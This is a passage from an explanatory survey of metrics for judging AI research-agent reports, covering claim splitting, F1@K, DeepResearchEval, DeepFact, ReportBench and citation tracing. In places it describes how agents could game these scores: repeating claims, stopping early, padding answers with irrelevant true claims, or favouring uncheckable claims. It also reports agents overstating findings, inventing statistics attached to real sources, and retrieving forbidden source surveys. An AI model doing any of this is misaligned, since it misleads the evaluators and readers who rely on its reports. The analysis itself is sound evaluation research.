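Repetition can raise precision when several answer claims may match the same gold claim. If the agent in the worked example restated one of its correct claims four times, its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 and its F1 from 0.615 to 0.727. Allowing each gold claim only one match would turn the four repeats into false positives and lower F1 to 0.471. That rule would stop agents from gaining by repetition, but it would also lower the score of a report that restates its findings in an ordinary closing summary.

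*Core* (2024) shows that metrics like FActScore often give high scores to repetitive or obvious text. It adds a filter that selects unique and informative claims before the metric checks them, which made the metrics harder to game. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) instead proposes keeping all the claims and taking their importance into account.

The splitter can also cause repetition. Wanner and colleagues found that some splitters add information step by step, producing one claim that a person earned a degree and another that the person earned a degree in mathematics. If the person never earned a degree, both claims are wrong and a single error counts twice.

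A claim can also lose the context it needs. One of the program's claims from the answer on racial bias is "Differences in predictions across race labels were small." From this claim alone, a judge can't tell which model made the predictions, what they were about, or that the notes were otherwise identical. The judge could match it to a finding about a different experiment, or fail to match it to the right one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) tests extractors for this problem by measuring whether the omitted context changes the verdict on a claim. Its own extractor, Claimify, was the least likely to leave out context that mattered. The original text entailed 99% of Claimify's claims, the highest share, tied with one other method. Claimify also identifies sentences that have several plausible readings even in context.

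Leaving long claims whole causes a different error. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tended to mark a multi-part statement as supported when the evidence covered only some parts. *DeepFact* (2026), which describes a checker for research reports, similarly lists failures to verify specialised details inside longer sentences.

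It is unclear whether splitting claims makes the verdicts more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that some earlier studies found improvements and others declines. In the experiments of *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialised checkers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. One explanation is that checkers differ in the size of claim they handle best, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that splitters often produce claims of a different size. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Giving every piece the same evidence didn't help on two datasets and could make the results worse.

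These studies measure the accuracy of verdicts, but precision and recall are calculated by counting claims, so the text must be split even if splitting doesn't improve the verdicts. Better extraction can at least make the counts more consistent. *CREDENCE* (2026) applies fixed rules to repair claims that still join several statements, which reduced violations by 47% to 100% across four splitters. Asking a language model to repair its own claims was less reliable, because another round could make them worse.

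A yes-or-no verdict can also miss overstatement in an intact claim. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for conclusions with some support but stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence from the documents and another collected qualifications and counterevidence. A judge model then rated the overstatement from 1 to 5. They tested seven systems on four datasets, and in every combination at least 22% of the claims scored 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading. The share was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

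### Agreement with experts

Ru and colleagues tested whether RAGChecker's scores follow human preferences. Two annotators compared 280 pairs of answers to the same question, rating each pair on a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". The difference in F1 between two answers correlated at 0.62 with the overall human preference, compared with 0.48 for the best competing metric and 0.70 between the two annotators. The gap between RAGChecker and the annotators was larger for correctness alone, at 0.50 versus 0.64.

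Agreement was lower on long research reports. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. Its score is the average of four measures:

- the share of required points that the report covers;
- the share of its paragraphs that are relevant;
- the share of its citations that support their claims;
- the share of its claims that their citations fully support.

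Five annotators with postgraduate degrees ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which gave 600 pairs. Two annotators judged each pair. They agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's score matched their judgments on 51.6%. A pair can also be a tie, so guessing would be right only about a third of the time. If a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, agreement between annotators rises to 82.9%. On pairs where the annotators agreed, the benchmark's score matched them 62.4% of the time.

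As with TREC's nuggets, agreement was better for whole systems than for single answers. Kendall's τ, adjusted for ties, was 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Much of the disagreement concerned Elicit, a commercial research tool whose reports did worse with the experts than on the benchmark. Hwang and colleagues had put all reports into the same format, which may have hurt Elicit's. Without Elicit, τ for systems rose to 0.70. Using other judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed the results little.

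An overall preference is a poor test of one component such as recall. In a smaller experiment, experts ranked reports on questions close to their own field, and the benchmark's recall score agreed with their rankings on 25.0% of pairs. When the same experts rated how completely each report covered what they expected, agreement rose to 58.3%. Agreement on citations reached 69% for recall and 75% for precision when the experts and the judge model assessed the same claims. In the main citation task, the experts had chosen their own claims, which explains some of the disagreement there.

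The benchmark's overall score agreed with the experts' preferences less often when they knew the topic better. It agreed on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near their field, and on 57.3% when they had written the questions themselves about topics they knew intimately. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

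## Scoring without a gold set by F1@K and DeepResearchEval

FIRE-Bench compares an agent's findings with those listed in a published paper, so it can count the ones the agent missed. Most questions people ask research agents have no such list. If someone asks for a review of investment in AI computing, many different sets of facts would make a good report, and nobody can write down every claim a good report might contain. A benchmark can still check each claim against sources and calculate precision, but it needs a substitute for recall.

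### Precision alone in FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures only precision, as the average share of supported claims over the prompts a system answered. Wanner and colleagues later used this metric to compare ways of splitting text. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia by hand. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

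The method assumes that all claims matter equally, that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself, and that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come close to meeting these conditions. Research reports often don't meet them because their sources may disagree.

Even for biographies, a claim can count against the score without being false. Annotators marked about 16% of PerplexityAI's claims as irrelevant, partly because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without those claims, its score would be about 85%. Min and colleagues also examined 30 of its unsupported claims. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another 7, the annotators inferred that the claim was wrong because Wikipedia didn't mention it. For example, one claim put the actress Julia Faye in the film *Cleopatra*, and neither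 Wikipedia page mentions the other. The annotators wrongly marked three more as unsupported, typically because the person's own page didn't mention the fact.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a judge model check each claim. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than the smaller model LLaMA, but most of its errors were accepting claims it should have rejected, and it scored ChatGPT's own biographies at 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers. A method built on LLaMA made more errors, but they largely cancelled out, and its score was 58.7%. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are reliable.

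FActScore has no penalty for omissions. ChatGPT declined to answer 14% of the prompts, and these refusals didn't count towards its score. Precision was also lower towards the end of a biography than at the start, so a system could have raised its score by stopping early.

### Recall up to K

In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims with Google Search and adds a form of recall. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, they considered it impossible in most cases to list every claim that an ideal long answer should include. They instead chose a number K, the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported, then:

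$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K} = \frac{2S}{T+\max(S,K)}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The last expression substitutes the first two into the F1 formula and shows how the incentives change at K. Below K, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score, as with ordinary F1. Above K, recall can't rise further, so an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim.

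The recall in this formula measures quantity, because any supported claim counts towards K, whether or not it helps to answer the question. An answer full of true but irrelevant claims can therefore have a recall of 1. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model with five published methods for making models more factual. One method rewards a model for each supported claim, and 36% of the biographies from the resulting model contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

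The choice of K can change scores greatly. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results for SAFE in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0% when K is 64 and 66.4% when K is 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5% with a K of 64, which implies about 39 supported claims per answer. *FactAlign* (2024) uses a K of 100 on questions from the same test set.

### VeriScore's changes

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept F1@K but changed how the claims and K are chosen. SAFE extracts everything in a text, including opinions and trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number". It also splits sentences into overlapping claims, a fault Wanner and colleagues found in some splitters. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a real-world event or state, and reads the neighbouring sentences so that each claim makes sense by itself. Annotators compared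 the two methods' lists of claims 360 times and preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of question, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. K ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for SAFE's own test questions. Setting K from the data seems less arbitrary than fixing it at 64, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test. If models that give longer answers are added, K rises and the score of an unchanged short answer falls. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the metric favours longer outputs and can penalise short, direct answers. They attribute one GPT-3.5 version's low score of 43.5 to its shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences. An older version averaged 16 sentences and scored 56.0.

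Other researchers have objected to K itself. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Beyond Precision* argues that model behaviour can't reveal how many facts a good answer needs, because that depends on the question and how much detail the user wants. K is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the judge model, but defines K as the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues counted all extracted claims. The newer definition lowers K and therefore raises recall. Amatya and colleagues found that K, the source of evidence and the judge model each affected the results more than any of the five training methods did.

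### Right, wrong and unknown in DeepResearchEval

*DeepResearchEval* applies claim checking to 100 reports from each of nine commercial research agents, collected between August and November 2025. A fact-checking agent built on GPT-5-mini divides each report into parts and picks out the main statements that outside sources could confirm, especially those about numbers, events, dates, places and people. It then searches the web for up to 30 steps and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. It checks statements whether or not the report cites a source for them.

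DeepResearchEval's factual score is the number of right statements divided by all checked statements, which is precision with unknowns counted as errors. The benchmark doesn't calculate F1@K, so the last two columns of the table are rough estimates from its published averages. They use K = 64, as in SAFE, and K = 20, which Amatya and colleagues used for biographies.

| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Precision | F1@20 | F1@64 |
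|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.90 | 47.65 | 2.23 | 8.02 | 82.3% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.99 | 66.65 | 4.16 | 16.18 | 76.6% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 25.08 | 19.17 | 1.81 | 4.10 | 76.4% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI | 45.98 | 35.04 | 2.72 | 8.22 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 | 37.45 | 27.11 | 3.36 | 6.34 | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Doubao | 80.75 | 56.12 | 7.43 | 17.20 | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
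| Grok 4 | 47.16 | 29.15 | 5.44 | 12.57 | 61.8% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.30 | 34.79 | 6.16 | 16.35 | 60.7% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 61.34 | 36.16 | 9.08 | 16.10 | 58.9% | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same precision, but an average Gemini report contains more than three times as many correct statements as one of DeepSeek's short reports. Their F1@K scores are nearly equal with a K of 20, but Gemini's is twice DeepSeek's with a K of 64. The same increase in K moves DeepSeek from fourth place to last and Perplexity, which has the lowest precision, from last to fifth. How DeepSeek compares with Gemini therefore depends on K, the number of facts a reader is assumed to want.

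The estimates are rough because F1@K, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, is normally calculated for each answer and then averaged. Gemini's average of 66.65 right statements is only just above 64, so some of its reports must have fewer than 64, and its true F1@64 is probably a little lower than 0.87.

DeepResearchEval measures completeness separately. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates each report for coverage, insight, clarity and other qualities, using criteria it writes for each task. Gemini's reports averaged 9.2 out of 10 for coverage and DeepSeek's 5.9. Manus had the highest precision but the second-lowest overall quality rating. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was rating reports from its own model family, DeepResearchEval repeated the ratings with GPT-5. GPT-5 gave much lower scores, but only two neighbouring systems swapped places in the ranking. The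 judge is told to ignore factual accuracy, so a false statement could still improve a report's coverage rating.

### What to do with "unknown"

About 21% of all the statements in these reports were unknown and 8% were wrong. The treatment of unknowns can therefore matter more than the number of proven errors. OpenAI's system trails DeepSeek's slightly when unknowns count as errors, at 76.2% to 76.4%. If they are left out, precision is the number of right statements divided by right plus wrong, and OpenAI's system leads:

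$$\frac{35.04}{35.04+2.72} = 0.928 \qquad \frac{19.17}{19.17+1.81} = 0.914$$

Claude and Grok 4 also swap ranks, and the gap between the best and worst of the nine systems shrinks from 23 percentage points to 16.

Counting unknowns as errors assumes they are all false, while leaving them out assumes they are true as often as the statements the checker could settle. The actual share of unknowns that are true is probably somewhere in between. If both systems have the same share, OpenAI's has higher precision whenever the share is above about 15%. But the share may differ between systems. Depending on how many unknowns are true, OpenAI's precision could be anywhere from 76% to 94% and DeepSeek's from 76% to 93%, so we can't tell from these counts which system is more accurate.

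Each rule also creates a different incentive. If unknowns lose credit, an agent has a reason to avoid specialised facts that are true but hard to find online. If unknowns don't count, an agent can protect its score by replacing checkable claims with ones nobody can check. Reporting all three counts, as DeepResearchEval does, at least lets readers see which is happening.

Many fact-checking metrics combine contradicted and inconclusive claims. People who labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues found that search results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". A low score may therefore mainly reflect a poor search.

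In an extreme example, *Beyond Precision* reuses the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study but checks claims only against passages retrieved for the question, without a new search for each claim. GPT-4o-mini's precision on these biographies was 13.3%, far below ChatGPT's 58.3% in 2023, most likely because the retrieved passages didn't cover most of what the model wrote. Unsupported claims were the largest category for every model on every dataset, and contradicted claims were much rarer.

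The distinction between "wrong" and "unknown" isn't sharp either. Under DeepResearchEval's instructions, a statement is wrong if it mixes accurate and inaccurate content, and unknown if part of it is correct and the rest can't be verified. One statement said that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced equipment and had moved on to mass production at 5 nanometres. The checker confirmed the first half and found no reliable source for the second. Under the instructions, the statement is unknown, but the checker labelled it wrong. In another case, a report described a basketball coaching certificate as a two-year programme. The checker found a source describing a three-year programme and labelled the statement unknown.

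*CompareDR* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme, in which a claim can be supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking enough material to judge. Its judge model is instructed not to treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction, and to count evidence for only one component of a claim as partial support. The judge must also give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does.

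### Errors in the checkers

Four experts labelled 80 statements to test DeepResearchEval's checker, and they agreed with it on 73%. An expert with help from GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disagreements and sided with the checker in 14. In one of those 14, a report said that training DeepSeek V3 took "2,788M" GPU hours. The correct figure is 2.788 million, a thousand times less, and the human annotator had missed the error. The comparison counts wrong and unknown as the same label, so it doesn't show how well the checker tells them apart. The gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek depends on that distinction.

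When the checker was at fault, it was sometimes too strict. One report put the price of a basic AI system for sorting patients by urgency at $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found a source with the same range but labelled the statement unknown because no official or peer-reviewed source had established the figure.

Older checkers use less evidence because they read only the short extracts on a search results page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two of SAFE's mistakes. SAFE rejected the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. It also accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after its searches returned repetitive and misleading results.

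### Errors in the experts' labels

Testing a checker requires correct labels, and *DeepFact* shows that experts often can't supply them for research reports. It recruited doctoral students who had published in the relevant fields. They wrote research questions in their own specialties, then chose the resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The claims they had to label included hidden test claims with known answers, most of which *DeepFact* made by planting an error in a real sentence. One changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300, and another swapped the findings of two papers.

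The experts labelled 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of these claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Their accuracy on ordinary claims may differ, since only about 27% of those turned out to be unsupported.

DeepFact therefore treats the labels as open to revision, in a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

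1. A checker labels every claim and gives its reasons.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence.
3. An auditor, here the original expert, compares the two explanations and changes the label if the checker's is stronger.
4. The benchmark then scores the checker against the revised labels.

The experts did this for three rounds, each with a stronger checker, and their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, they corrected 32 errors by accepting the checker's verdict, and got 4 claims wrong that they had previously got right because they accepted it. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the checker had got wrong. This suggests that the improvement came from the checker's evidence, and that a second look alone would not have helped much.

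The final test set has 621 claims from 15 reports. *DeepFact* uses it to compare its own checker, DeepFact-Eval, with older checkers, all running on GPT-4.1. Precision and recall in this table refer to claims labelled as supported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
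| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

About 59% of the claims in the test set are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have been as accurate as FIRE and more accurate than SAFE and VeriScore. Those last two rejected roughly 60% of the supported claims. If they did the same when calculating F1@K, they would greatly undercount a research report's supported claims and lower both its precision and its recall. GPT-Researcher, a research agent adapted into a checker, made the opposite mistake and accepted almost everything. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, retrieves full documents and asks follow-up questions about each one. With GPT-5, its accuracy rose to 87.2%.

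Some of the gap comes from the design of the test. Each claim in the benchmark is a full sentence, while SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE judge smaller pieces, and one rejected piece makes the whole sentence unsupported. If a sentence has four true pieces and a checker independently accepts each with a probability of 90%, it accepts the sentence only 66% of the time. DeepFact-Eval also influenced the labels, because it was the checker in the last two rounds of revision. But those revisions don't fully explain its lead, because none of the older checkers beat it on the hidden claims, whose answers were set in advance.

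Better checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16 per claim, or about $100 for a report with 87 statements. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

Older benchmarks have unreliable labels too. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts. In 12 of those cases, the abstract didn't justify the label. One such claim was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. SciFact labels it as supported, but the abstract reports only that common variants of the gene showed no convincing link, and a rare variant does raise the risk. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels. Experts re-examined 30 of those 90 claims without seeing the label or DeepFact-Eval's verdict,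 and reached the same conclusion as DeepFact-Eval on 28.

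## Cited papers and sourced statements in ReportBench

Nobody can list everything a good research report should contain, but for literature surveys it is possible to come close. The reference list of a published survey shows which papers experts in the field thought worth citing. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these lists as gold sets. Agents write surveys of the same fields, and the papers they cite are scored separately from the statements they make.

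### Requests and scoring

Li and colleagues collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys from a preprint archive and extracted the references that each survey's main text cites. A language model then read each survey and wrote a request to which that survey would be the ideal answer. Some requests name the field in a single sentence, some list its main subtopics in a paragraph, and some are long briefs that may restrict which journals or languages to use. The test itself has 100 surveys from a range of fields, with one request for each.

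Every request has a cut-off date, so that agents cite only papers the survey's authors could have known. Some agents ignored the date and retrieved the original survey, so the requests now name that survey and forbid its use.

One request is for advances in representing radar data for self-driving cars, using papers published before April 2025. The request is so short that an agent has to guess which parts of the field the gold list covers. Other experts would also have chosen partly different papers, so a cited paper that isn't on the list may still be good.

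To score references, ReportBench fetches every page the report links to and uses a language model to pick out the scholarly papers and their titles. It then compares these titles with the gold list to calculate precision and recall.

If a statement has a link, ReportBench uses GPT-4o to find the most relevant passage on the linked page and judge whether it supports the statement. If a factual statement has no link, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web and vote three times each on whether it is true. Unlike DeepResearchEval, ReportBench doesn't give them an "unknown" option.

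The table gives the averages per report from July 2025. The last four systems are ordinary language models with a search tool and a limit of five tool calls.

| System | References | Precision | Recall | Cited statements | Supported | Uncited statements | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 0.385 | 0.033 | 88.2 | 78.9% | 38.9 | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 0.145 | 0.036 | 96.2 | 72.9% | 49.6 | 92.2% |
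| o3 | 12.3 | 0.299 | 0.031 | 16.2 | 31.4% | 11.5 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 0.337 | 0.021 | 14.9 | 73.7% | 17.1 | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 0.269 | 0.010 | 6.6 | 59.2% | 9.4 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5 | 0.237 | 0.012 | 12.1 | 44.9% | 11.5 | 98.5% |

OpenAI's agent runs on o3, and the two score similarly on references. But the linked pages support 79% of the agent's cited statements and only 31% of o3's, so citing the right papers doesn't ensure that a system describes them correctly.

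### The ceiling on recall

A recall of 0.033 looks terrible, but a report with ten references can't cover much of a long reference list. The length of the gold list can be estimated from the scores. Precision times the number of references gives the number of matches, about 3.8 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Gemini, and dividing by recall gives the length of the list:

$$\frac{0.385 \times 9.89}{0.033} \approx 115 \qquad \frac{0.145 \times 32.42}{0.036} \approx 131$$

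With a list of that length, ten correct references would have a recall of about 0.08, estimated from averages. Li and colleagues report that the gold lists average 153 references, which would make the maximum recall about 0.065. The two estimates probably differ because averaging separate recall scores gives extra weight to surveys with short lists. On either estimate, OpenAI's agent reached roughly half of the recall possible for the number of references it cited.

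The maximum F1 is low too. A report that cited only ten references, all of them correct, would have an F1 of 20/163, or 0.12, against a list of 153. When reports cite so few references, recall mostly reflects precision and the number of references, so it adds little to those two figures. Li and colleagues also treat recall as secondary, partly because many references in a survey support the same or overlapping statements.

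Gemini's reports had about 22 more references than OpenAI's but only about one more match, which explains why their recall was so similar.

Newer agents face the same limit. *Lacuna* (Weiss, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four report-writing agents on 25 machine learning surveys from ReportBench. The surveys cite roughly 140 papers each, while the agents cite about 6 to 16. The best F1 was 0.052, from the team's own agent. LangChain's agent matched only 13 gold references across the 25 reports, compared with 72 for GPT-Researcher. Yet LangChain's reports scored 7.42 out of 10 for overall quality, and GPT-Researcher's scored 5.24. A report can evidently be rated highly for quality while citing almost none of the papers the experts cited.

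### Longer lists in TaxoBench

Agents can exceed the ceiling by listing more papers. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect papers on a topic and arrange them in a tree of subtopics. The gold sets come from 72 surveys about language models and include only the papers that fit into each survey's classification, an average of about 53 per survey. They tested seven agents in late 2025 and three newer models later.

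| Agent | Papers listed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 35.4 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Qwen, original test | 42.8 | 4.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.2 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

OpenAI's agent has about six times the recall it had in ReportBench but lower precision, mainly because it listed more papers and the gold sets are shorter.

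GPT-5.6 Sol listed 59 more papers than OpenAI's older agent but found only about 1.5 more gold papers, or one for every 40 added. Its F1 was lower because, at an F1 of 24.4%, extra papers raise the score only if more than about one in eight is on the gold list. Long lists also limit precision. Even if Qwen3.8-Max had found all 53 gold papers, its precision would have been only about 31%. Qwen3.8-Max still clearly improved on the older Qwen model, with far higher recall and about the same precision.

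The comparison isn't exact because the prompts differed. The older agents got the survey's title, while the newer models got a neutral description of the topic and an instruction not to copy existing surveys. The original seven also had different instructions from one another. Three could list only papers from one preprint archive, and Gemini's prompt mistakenly described every field as "LLM alignment". Results also varied between runs. OpenAI's agent averaged 17.8% recall over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

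Across the original 504 runs, agents retrieved the source survey 119 times. Zhang and colleagues note that this can't raise recall directly, because no survey is in its own gold set. An agent could still have copied the survey's reference list, but the older Qwen agent, which made 77 of the 119 retrievals, had one of the lowest recall scores.

Zhang and colleagues calculate recall by pooling the gold papers of all surveys, but they calculate precision for each survey and then average it. Averaging recall in the same way would raise the recall of OpenAI's agent from 20.9% to 22.1% and would not change the order of the seven agents.

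### True and supported

In ReportBench, 78.9% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent matched their sources, and the judges considered 95.8% of its uncited statements true. The figures for Gemini's agent were 72.9% and 92.2%. The higher percentages for uncited statements don't show that they were more reliable, because the first percentage measures whether the cited source supports a statement, while the second measures whether a statement is true.

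DeepResearchEval's example, that DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, illustrates all four combinations. The cited pages in this table are hypothetical.

| Statement in the report | Cited page | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.788 million hours | Gives 2.788 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2.788 million hours | Doesn't mention training time | Yes | No |
| 2,788 million hours | Misprints it as 2,788 million | No | Yes |
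| 2,788 million hours | Gives 2.788 million | No | No |

ReportBench's check of cited statements would accept the misprint and reject the correct figure with the irrelevant source, while a check against the open web should do the opposite. Some of the 21% of cited statements that failed may therefore be true, and some that passed may be false. LiveDRBench scores accuracy and sourcing together, so a correct claim with the wrong source gets no credit.

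The judges may also have inflated some scores for uncited statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the judges, and they have the two highest scores in that column. A model that makes a factual error may repeat it when checking its own statement, although searching the web should reduce this risk.

Li and colleagues give two examples of failed citations. OpenAI's agent credited a method for training models to write database queries to "Kulkarni *et al.*". The linked paper describes such a method, but Kulkarni isn't one of its authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from camera images and linked to a page that doesn't exist. The system may exist, but readers can't use the link to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented sources from real sources that don't support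 the statement, while ReportBench's support score counts both as mismatches.

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the statement. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 language models as research agents. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. As agents searched more, with the limit on tool calls rising from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

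Part of the difference from ReportBench's figures may come from how the two studies pair statements with sources. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the agent didn't mean it to cover.

### Where citation mistakes enter

A support score doesn't show how a mistake arose. Many research agents are made up of several agents. Typically, searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report, so a fact or its citation can get lost at each step. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced these losses in three open-source systems on 20 research tasks.

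Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, and assumes that this material is correct. It distinguishes four kinds of mistake:

- **Hallucination:** the material doesn't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence depends on material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the agent dropped it. One orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and left out the link in its notes.
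- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept only some of the citations it needed. One sentence said that PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, but the cited press release supports only the $1 billion.

A sentence labelled a "hallucination" here may still be true. In one case, an orchestrator added details about a Japanese food safety study that weren't in its notes, although the study's web page discusses some of them.

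The method traces each mistake in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent made no mistake, the method checks the agent that supplied the material, and so on. The table shows how often each agent made mistakes in a sample of its sentences, and what share of the final report's mistakes were traced to it.

| System | Agent | Sentences with mistakes | Share of final mistakes |
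|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher | 14.9% | 0% |

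AI-Q's orchestrator makes far fewer mistakes than its researchers, but tracing attributes most of the mistakes in the final report to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

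Searchers made few mistakes when they summarized one page at a time, as in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's searcher, which summarizes several pages together, made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

The sources supported 58.7% of the statements that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues call this share "citation recall", which is unrelated to ReportBench's recall of references. About 31% of AI-Q's final mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 95% of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented statistic to a real source. It uses a smaller model throughout, which may explain the difference, but the study didn't test the same system with different models.

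The judge model, GPT-5 mini, is fallible too. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched the final human labels 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of supported statements from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Neither change noticeably affected the reports' quality ratings. The standard errors of these shares are 3 to 4 points, so gains of about 5 points are encouraging but uncertain.

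## F1 and fully correct answers in DeepSearchQA and WideSearch

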